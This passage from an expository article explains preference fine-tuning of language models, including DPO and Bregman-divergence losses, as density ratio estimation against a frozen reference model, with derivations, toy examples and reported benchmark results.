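# Fine-tuned language models as density ratio estimators against their reference model

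## What does it mean to read a fine-tuned model as a density ratio estimator?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually pre-train one on a large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then fine-tune it again against some measure of quality, often human judgements about which of two answers is better. During that last stage, they commonly compare the model with a frozen copy saved at the start of the stage. Dividing the probability the trained model gives an answer to a prompt by the probability the frozen copy gives it produces a density ratio. Under the usual training objective, the logarithm of this ratio acts as a score for the answer. Fine-tuning then looks like estimating the ratio of two distributions, a problem statisticians already knew.

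### Two models and the ratio between them

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an output. An output is a sequence of tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model produces one after another. A *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, written $\pi(y|x)$ (the word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

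$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen model that the fine-tuned model is compared against. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes it as typically a copy of the policy from before training, though the mathematics does not require this.

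The *density ratio* is $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. A value of 3 means that the policy produces this output three times as often as the reference model does. "Density" usually refers to continuous quantities, but text is discrete, so these are ordinary probabilities. Because the probability of a sequence is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens, and small differences add up. The log-ratio is measured in *nats*, the unit of the natural logarithm, where one nat is a factor of $e$, about 2.718. If a policy raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token answer by an average of 0.02 nats, the log-ratio of the answer is 4 and the ratio is about 55.

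The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average log-ratio of two distributions, taken over outputs drawn from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the arguments gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi)$, which averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's outputs and generally has a different value. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ becomes infinite if the policy can produce any output outside the reference model's *support*, the set of outputs to which the reference model gives nonzero probability.

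### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ gives each output a reward. The standard objective asks for a policy with high average reward that stays close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty: the reward usually comes from a learned model that is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

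This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on training from human feedback, goes through it one line at a time. Start by writing the KL divergence as an average, so that the whole objective becomes the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ under $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

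Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the logarithm, which leaves the average of $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not sum to 1. Their sum is called the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

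$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, the minimum is where the KL term is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The unique best policy $\pi^*$ is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

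Multiplying back by $-\beta$ gives the objective as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, a form that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses. Any policy therefore falls short of the best attainable score by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) puts the same thing in Bayesian terms, where the reference model is a prior over outputs, the reward acts as evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

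In a toy example with $\beta = 1$, there are three possible outputs, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3.

| Output | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | Ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.414 | 0.592 | −0.524 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.788 | 0.467 | 1.609 | 0.476 |
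| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.119 | 11.891 | 2.476 |
| Sum | 1 | | $Z$ = 1.689 | 1 | | |

The best policy gives C nearly twelve times its reference probability, and C is still the least likely of the three. Moving everything onto C would earn a reward of 3 at a KL cost of $\log 100 \approx 4.605$, a net score of −1.605. Leaving the reference model alone scores 0.32. The optimum scores $\log Z \approx 0.524$, made up of an average reward of 0.823 less a KL divergence of 0.299 nats. (In the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)$ is 0.204 nats, which is also the amount by which the reference model misses the optimum.)

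### From the policy back to the reward

Look at the last column of the table. The log-ratios of A and B differ by 1, and those of B and C differ by 2, and these are the differences between their rewards. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for $r$ shows why:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ and the reference model together determine the reward up to a scale $\beta$ and a constant that depends only on the prompt. They don't determine the scale because doubling both $\beta$ and every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

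The constant is harder to get at, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every output the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues found a way of never computing it. They used the *Bradley-Terry model* of preferences, which says that a person comparing two outputs prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two outputs and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the toy case people would choose C over B with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$. Only the difference of two rewards enters the formula. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it drops out of the subtraction.

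What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two policies. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

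Here $y_w$ is the output the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Lambert's version of the code is four lines long, and its only inputs are the log-probabilities of the two outputs under the two models. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss on each comparison is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Over many comparisons between B and C, the average loss is lowest when the difference inside $\sigma$ equals the true reward gap of 2.

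The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that every family of equivalent rewards has a member of this form. It is the member for which $Z(x) = 1$. In the toy case, subtracting 0.524 from each reward gives this member and reproduces the log-ratio column. The amount subtracted differs from prompt to prompt, so comparing implicit rewards is justified for answers to the same prompt but not for answers to different prompts.

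Many variants of DPO have appeared since 2023, but Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, still call its log-ratio form of the reward the de facto standard. They also interpret the ratio without using a reward. Dividing each density ratio by the sum of all of them gives a distribution describing the information that turns the reference model into the policy. For A, B and C it is 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, so most of what distinguishes $\pi^*$ from the reference model concerns C. Won and colleagues prove that when preference data encode this information, the log-ratio is the only form of reward with which preference training recovers the target policy. In their synthetic tests, DPO came closer to the target than four alternative losses. The researchers built the data to satisfy the theorem's condition, so the tests confirm the mathematics more than they show how real annotators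 behave.

### The ratio one can compute and the ratio one wants

So far there have been two ratios in play, and the whole density ratio reading depends on keeping them apart.

The *computed ratio* is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it involves no estimation. Its logarithm is the sum of the output's token log-probabilities under the fine-tuned model minus the same sum under the reference model. This can be calculated for any output, including one that neither model would ever produce by itself.

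The *target ratio* is $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It cannot be computed, because $\pi^*$ depends on a reward known only through data. Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that the computed ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ approximates the target ratio, and in that sense the fine-tuned model is an estimator.

*Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (Benevedes and Thaler, 2025) describes the usual problem in density ratio estimation, which is to estimate the ratio at a given point using samples from two distributions whose functional forms are unknown. In the paper's particle physics application, a simulator produces sprays of particles that began with a quark or a gluon, but no one can write down the probability of a particular spray. With language models, the denominator is available as an explicit function, which is a substantial advantage. *Fisher Efficient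 Inference of Intractable Models* (2018), a statistics paper unrelated to language models, argues that an explicit density is much more useful than samples from it, especially in high dimensions, where samples rarely capture the fine structure.

But this advantage applies only to the denominator. Information about the numerator still comes from samples, such as thousands of preference labels or rewards on sampled outputs. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) has the same asymmetry when it rewrites DPO as a ratio-matching problem. It matches a ratio of the two models, computed with forward passes, to the odds that annotators prefer one output over another. We cannot evaluate those odds at a given point and know them only through sampled labels.

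Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, write that existing preference methods, in their basic idea, "estimate the density ratio between the aligned model and the given reference model". They name DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm long used with a separate reward model) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad). For PPO, they argue from the closed form above that the optimum is the reference model multiplied by a ratio proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so finding the optimum amounts to finding the ratio. Takahashi and colleagues go further and design their method to fit the ratio, using $p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to model the ratio between the distribution of preferred answers and the reference distribution. *TokenRatio* (2026) lists density ratio matching as a separate line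 of work with a choice of losses.

The computed ratio can be far from the target ratio even after training that looks successful. Suppose a run on the toy problem ends with probabilities 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 for A, B and C. Its score on the objective is 0.496, within about 5 per cent of the maximum of 0.524. But the computed ratio for C is 5, while the target ratio is 11.9. The implied reward gap between A and B is 0.99, almost the true value of 1, while the implied gap between A and C is 2.05 where it should be 3. The objective averages over what the policy produces, and the policy seldom produces C, so an error there lowers the score only slightly.

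### When the identity holds

The step from log-ratio to reward is algebra. For any policy that shares the reference model's support, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is *a* reward under which that policy would be optimal. Whether it is also the reward that produced the training data depends on conditions that real training only partly meets.

**The policy has to be the exact optimum.** Kim and colleagues remark that in practice it often isn't, because models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect. The run that ended at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 is a small example. The objective also needs a KL penalty, but *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points to several recent projects that got better performance with $\beta = 0$. Without the penalty, the optimum of the toy problem puts all the probability on C. The log-ratios of A and B are then both minus infinity, so they no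 longer show that B was better than A.

**The reference model must give every output a positive probability.** Where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is zero, $\pi^*$ is also zero, however high the reward, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. Rafailov and colleagues assume positive probability everywhere, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* adds that the partition function and the divergences must be finite. Standard language models meet the positivity condition because their last layer exponentiates scores to produce probabilities, so no token gets exactly zero. But in practice, an output with probability $10^{-40}$ never appears in samples from the reference model, so those samples contain no information about it.

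**The family of policies has to contain $\pi^*$.** The derivation minimizes over all distributions, as if each output's probability could be set independently. A neural network can't do this, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a counterexample with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, with $\theta = 0$ as the reference model. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers the second's. If most of the comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ because people prefer the first, and the second response, which is the best of the three, becomes less likely. At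 $\theta = 0.1$ the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.97.

Noise doesn't cause this error, since Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the ranking still comes out wrong. They show that DPO picks the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the policy family can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair was compared, so the result depends on the mix of comparisons. They note that training a separate reward model and then optimising the same one-parameter policy against it avoids this defect, because the average reward can then never fall below its starting value.

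Benevedes and Thaler distinguish *uncertainty*, which comes from having finite data and shrinks with more data, from *mismodelling*, a mismatch that no setting of the parameters can remove, however much data there is. The counterexample involves only mismodelling, so the many statistical bounds on the uncertainty of ratio estimates do not cover it.

Two further conditions apply to particular uses. First, DPO requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Higuchi and Suzuki prove that no fit under that assumption can produce some patterns of preference. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards can match their preferences. The closed form doesn't require this assumption, since it holds for any starting reward. Second, the policy alone must determine the output. This condition fails when an agent acts over many steps in an environment that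 responds partly at random. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that terms for the value of intermediate states, which cancel in the deterministic case, then remain in the sum, so the log-ratio no longer gives the exact reward.

### Three uses of one ratio

People put the ratio to work in three ways, and these differ in which ratio they need.

The logarithm of the density ratio can be used as a *reward* to score outputs. DPO does this during training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does it afterwards. It takes a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, computes the log-ratio between that model and its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and uses the result as a training signal in place of the model's own output distribution. The relevant quantity for a reward is the difference in log-ratio between answers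 to the same prompt.

The ratio can serve as an *importance weight*, which lets us use samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. We can average a quantity under the policy by drawing outputs from the reference model and multiplying each output's value by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ before averaging. For the optimum of the toy problem, this gives an average reward of 0.823. Output C supplies 43 per cent of that average, although it appears only once in a hundred reference samples. A separate body of theory covers how many samples such an average needs.

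Finally, the KL term in the training objective penalizes the mean log-ratio over the policy's own outputs. PPO implementations apply this penalty by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled output.

The computed ratio is the right one for the penalty. The run that ended at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 is 0.154 nats from its reference model, whatever $\pi^*$ may be. The computed ratio is also the correct importance weight for converting reference samples into averages under the trained policy, so the average reward of 0.65 it gives is that policy's true average. Estimation error arises when someone uses the computed ratio in place of the target ratio, which always happens when outputs are scored by their implicit reward.

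## Which ratio does each training method estimate, and with what loss?

Statisticians estimate a density ratio either by *plug-in* estimation, where they fit the two distributions separately and divide one fit by the other, or by *direct* estimation, where they fit the ratio itself from samples of both. The usual argument for direct estimation is that division compounds errors. For example, if the fitted denominator is 0.001 where the true value is 0.002, the ratio doubles. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make this argument for language models in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, saying that separate estimates hardly work because the errors accumulate.

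Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is the plug-in case. It maximises the average log-probability of the examples, which amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. This loss does not include the reference model, so the ratio is computed afterwards by dividing the trained model's probability by the starting checkpoint's. Since the checkpoint's probabilities are known exactly, only the numerator can be wrong, and a 10 per cent error in $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is a 10 per cent error in the ratio. Accumulating errors are therefore less of a concern here than in the general statistical problem, where both densities must be estimated.

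### One family of losses

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed in 2012 that many of the direct methods minimise the same kind of quantity, a *Bregman divergence*, and differ only in the choice of a convex function $h$. Write $r^*$ for the true ratio of a numerator distribution to a denominator distribution, and $r$ for the fitted ratio. The graph of a convex function lies above its tangents. The Bregman divergence at a point is the height of the graph at $r^*$ above the tangent drawn at $r$, so it is zero only when the two are equal. Averaging over the denominator gives

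$$D_h(r^*\|r) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{de}}\big[h(r^*) - h(r) - h'(r)(r^*-r)\big].$$

This still contains the unknown $r^*$, but two facts remove it. The term $h(r^*)$ does not depend on the fit, so it can go. And multiplying by $r^*$ inside an average over the denominator turns it into an average over the numerator. What remains needs only samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{de}}\big[h'(r)\,r - h(r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{nu}}\big[h'(r)\big].$$

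Three members of the family matter for language models. KLIEP is short for the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, and LSIF for least-squares importance fitting.

| Member | $h(r)$ | Loss on a denominator sample | Loss on a numerator sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $r\log r-(1+r)\log(1+r)$ | $\log(1+r)$ | $\log(1+1/r)$ |
| KLIEP | $r\log r - r$ | $r$ | $-\log r$ |
| LSIF | $(r-1)^2/2$ | $r^2/2$ | $-r$ |

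The logistic loss in this family trains an ordinary classifier to predict which distribution a sample came from, and $r$ is the classifier's odds that the sample came from the numerator distribution.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three losses lead to $r^*$. Otherwise, they weight errors differently. In the imperfect toy run from the previous section, the ratio for output C was 5 instead of 11.9. C accounts for 77 per cent of the divergence under the logistic loss, 93 per cent under KLIEP and 99 per cent under LSIF, although the reference model produces it only once in a hundred samples. KLIEP and especially LSIF therefore do more than the logistic loss to correct errors in a large ratio on a rare output, but they also react more to noise there.

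For a language model whose probabilities sum to 1, the KLIEP loss reduces to the supervised fine-tuning loss when the estimated ratio is $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The average of $r$ over reference samples is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ over all outputs, which is always 1. The rest of the loss is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the numerator's samples, plus a constant. The plug-in method and one of the classical direct methods therefore coincide, so it is more useful to ask which samples a training method puts in the numerator and which in the denominator.

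### The ratio as the odds of a label

Kim and colleagues put preference labels there. Their method, Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO), starts from the closed form for the ideal policy. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels the partition function:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{p(y_w\succ y_l|x)}{p(y_l\succ y_w|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

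Rearranging gives a data ratio and a model ratio that agree when the policy is ideal:

$$R_{\mathrm{data}} = \frac{p(y_l\succ y_w|x)}{p(y_w\succ y_l|x)},\qquad R_\theta = \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]^\beta.$$

The data ratio is the odds that an annotator would have given the opposite label. In the toy problem, annotators prefer C to B with probability 0.881, so the ratio is 0.119/0.881, or 0.135. The model ratio $R_\theta$ is a ratio of two density ratios, raised to the power $\beta$. It equals $e^{-m}$, where the *margin* $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, so $R_\theta$ is below 1 when the model ranks the pair correctly.

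Estimating a ratio normally takes two sets of samples, and a preference dataset contains only one. Kim and colleagues get the second from the first. Swapping the two responses turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$, so every recorded label, read backwards, also serves as a numerator sample. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)\big].$$

The logistic $h$, scaled by one half, gives $\log(1+R_\theta)$, the DPO loss. KLIEP gives $R_\theta+\log R_\theta$, and LSIF, with $h=(R-1)^2$, gives $R_\theta^2-2/R_\theta$. Kim and colleagues prove that every valid $h$ leads to the same $\pi^*$ if the model has enough capacity. Any difference in the losses' results in practice must therefore come from finite data, limited capacity or incomplete optimisation.

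They also add their own member to the family, the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), whose parameter $\lambda$ moves it between KLIEP-like and LSIF-like behaviour. They test the family on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against those that annotators had preferred. Replacing DPO's loss with KLIEP or LSIF changed the win rate little. DPO and KLIEP each won 48.5 per cent of the comparisons, LSIF won 50.5 per cent and SBA won 57.0 per cent. SBA also produced more varied text than DPO, with a predictive entropy of 3.01 against 2.80. On summarisation with GPT-J, the win rate was 47.0 per cent for DPO and 61.0 per cent for SBA.

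Kim and colleagues' best-known result comes from applying their BPO loss on top of SimPO, a method that scores answers without a reference model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this combination won 55.9 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval2, a test of instruction following, after a correction for answer length. SimPO alone won 53.7 per cent and DPO 48.2. The result therefore supports the choice of loss more than the density ratio reading. In a test on Mistral-7B that kept the reference model, the new loss raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 19.1.

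BPO did less well in an outside comparison. *TokenRatio* used BPO with the SBA loss as a baseline, and it averaged slightly below DPO over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (58.3 against 59.3 for Mistral 7B, and 65.7 against 66.2 for Llama 3 8B). These benchmarks don't measure judged preference, so both sets of results can be right.

### How hard each loss pushes

Every loss in the BPO family moves the model in the same direction on a given pair: up on the preferred response, down on the other. What $h$ changes is the size of the push. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the weight that multiplies each pair's gradient,

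$$W_h(R) = R^2h''(R)+\tfrac{1}{R}h''(1/R),$$

and use it to compare the losses. Filling in numbers for three margins shows how much the weights differ. The SBA row uses $\lambda=0.2$ and a scaling constant of 4, which makes its starting weight equal to DPO's.

| Loss | $W_h(R)$ | Wrong by 3 ($R\approx20.1$) | Start of training ($R=1$) | Right by 3 ($R\approx0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $R/(1+R)$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
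| KLIEP | $R+1$ | 21.1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| LSIF | $2R^2+2/R$ | 807 | 4 | 40.2 |
| SBA | $(R^{1.2}+R^{-0.2})/4$ | 9.3 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The logistic weight never exceeds 1, however badly the model ranks a pair. The other weights grow without limit as the ranking gets worse, in proportion to $R$ for KLIEP, $R^2$ for LSIF and $R^{\lambda+1}$ for SBA. A large weight is useful if the model is wrong, but if the annotator made a mistake, the mislabeled pair gets the largest weight in the batch.

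As the last column shows, DPO almost stops training on a pair once it has ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin. On such pairs, the LSIF weight rises again, and the SBA weight also rises, slowly, when $\lambda$ is positive, so these losses keep widening the margin. Kim and colleagues observed this spread in the margins as they raised $\lambda$, and they suggest that it explains the better win rates.

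Nguyen and colleagues want the weights to grow. Their data label each response as safe or unsafe, and their reward subtracts a penalty $C$ from unsafe ones. This multiplies $R$ by $e^{C}$ when the preferred response is safe and the other is not, so a loss with growing weights concentrates on those pairs. The logistic member of their family of losses is SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety margin had no derivation. In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their SBA version gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than SafeDPO and three other baselines.

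Only mild growth worked, though. The best setting was $\lambda=0.2$, and both scores collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0. The method may be this sensitive because the weights are so large. With the chosen penalty of 30, a pair with a safe winner starts at $R=e^{30}$, about $10^{13}$, and its weight is about $10^{15}$. Training clips gradients to a norm of 10, so how far the model moves on those pairs presumably depends more on the clipping than on the loss.

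### The ratio as a comparison of responses

BPO estimates a ratio of label probabilities. Xiao and colleagues instead estimate a ratio of response distributions, $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ is the distribution that the preferred responses come from. Higuchi and Suzuki's DDRO and Takahashi and colleagues' relative version, RDRO, also use ratios of response distributions.

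Xiao and colleagues begin by arguing that training from human feedback already imitates the chosen responses. Take a policy of the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}/Z$ and fit it to those responses by maximum likelihood. The loss on one of them is

$$-r(x,y_w) + \log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible output, so computing it is intractable. Xiao and colleagues replace $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with a distribution that puts probability one half on $y_w$ and one half on $y_l$. The sum then has only two terms, and up to a constant the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss used in ordinary reward modelling.

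The replacement has a price. In the original loss, raising the reward of any output raises the sum, so a high reward on an unseen output costs something. Afterwards each pair restrains only its own two members. The optimum moves as well. Suppose each pair consists of two independent draws from the reference model, which Xiao and colleagues describe as typical, and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two-term loss then recovers the true rewards. The original loss recovers $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and under these conditions $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can never exceed 2, since even a response that wins every comparison is only the better of two draws. The toy problem makes the gap concrete:

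| Output | True reward | $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Chosen / reference | Chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.592 | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| B | 1 | 1.609 | 1.316 | 1.923 |
| C | 3 | 11.891 | 1.854 | 12.742 |

A model that perfectly imitated the chosen responses would produce C in 1.9 per cent of its answers, whereas the ideal policy produces it in 11.9 per cent. Learning a reward from such pairs is therefore different from imitating the chosen responses.

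The equivalence does hold when the chosen response comes from one distribution $p$ and the rejected response independently from another, $q$. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the reward equals $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant. If $q$ is the reference model and $p$ is a better source, such as human experts, the fitted reward is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Xiao and colleagues use this contrastive argument to present DPO as a special case of their framework. The resulting policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ when $\beta=1$. With a smaller $\beta$, DPO raises the ratio to the power $1/\beta$, which moves the policy past $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$, further from the reference model.

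Their own method, Direct Imitation Learning (DIL), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and fits the ratio with a Bregman loss. Substituting $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the ratio and choosing LSIF gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DIL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} + \frac12\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The denominator samples should come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses because they want to make those less likely, and they report that this works well. The target then becomes the ratio of chosen to rejected, shown in the last column of the table. In the toy problem, this brings the method nearer to the ideal policy, since the gaps between log-ratios are 0.94 and 1.89, close to the true reward gaps of 1 and 2. However, no language model can match these ratios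 exactly, because multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives a total of 1.21, and probabilities must sum to 1.

DIL also has a logistic version, which uses the same generator $h$ as DPO but estimates a different ratio. It applies the loss to each response's ratio separately, while DPO applies it only to the difference between the two log-ratios. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 46.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 38.7 after DPO. With DIL it scored 49.4 in the logistic version, 49.0 with LSIF and 51.0 with the KLIEP-type loss. The choice among DIL's three losses changed the score by at most 2.0 points, far less than the 10.7-point gap between DPO and logistic DIL, which differ in the ratio they estimate.

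A plausible reason is that the DPO loss stays the same if both log-ratios fall by the same amount, so training can make even the preferred response less likely. Xiao and colleagues observed this decline on Mistral-7B, where it was smallest for the DIL variants. On GSM8K with Mistral, however, KTO scored 36.6 and DIL with LSIF scored 32.2.

### Which data make the log-ratio the right reward

The contrastive rule also explains the uniqueness result of Won and colleagues, who reverse the roles. In their set-up the *chosen* responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true when developers have already fine-tuned that model on the chosen responses. The rejected ones come from some worse policy $\pi_l$. The best-fitting reward is then $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. DPO sets $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equal to this, so it recovers the target exactly when

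$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \propto \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The step from the rejected responses to the reference model must point in the same direction as the step from the reference model to the target. The uniqueness of the log-ratio reward depends on this condition. If preferences instead reflect the target policy directly, in proportion to $\pi^*(y)^\beta$, the right reward is $\beta\log\pi$, which does not involve the reference model. Won and colleagues found that the description with the ratio fits real instruction-following datasets better.

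Solving the condition for $\pi_l$ shows that rejected responses should be sampled in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^\beta$. In the toy problem with $\beta=1$, this means sampling A 86.7 per cent of the time, B 13.2 per cent and C 0.06 per cent. Developers disagree about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the chosen ones or only slightly worse. By this formula, neither is right in general, because the right contrast depends on how far the target lies from the reference model. Nobody can sample exactly this way, since $\pi^*$ is unknown, so the formula is more useful for working out which target a given $\pi_l$ implies. For any distribution of rejected responses, the target proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$ satisfies the condition, and DPO will aim for that policy even if the developer intended a different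 one.

### When the model cannot express the ratio

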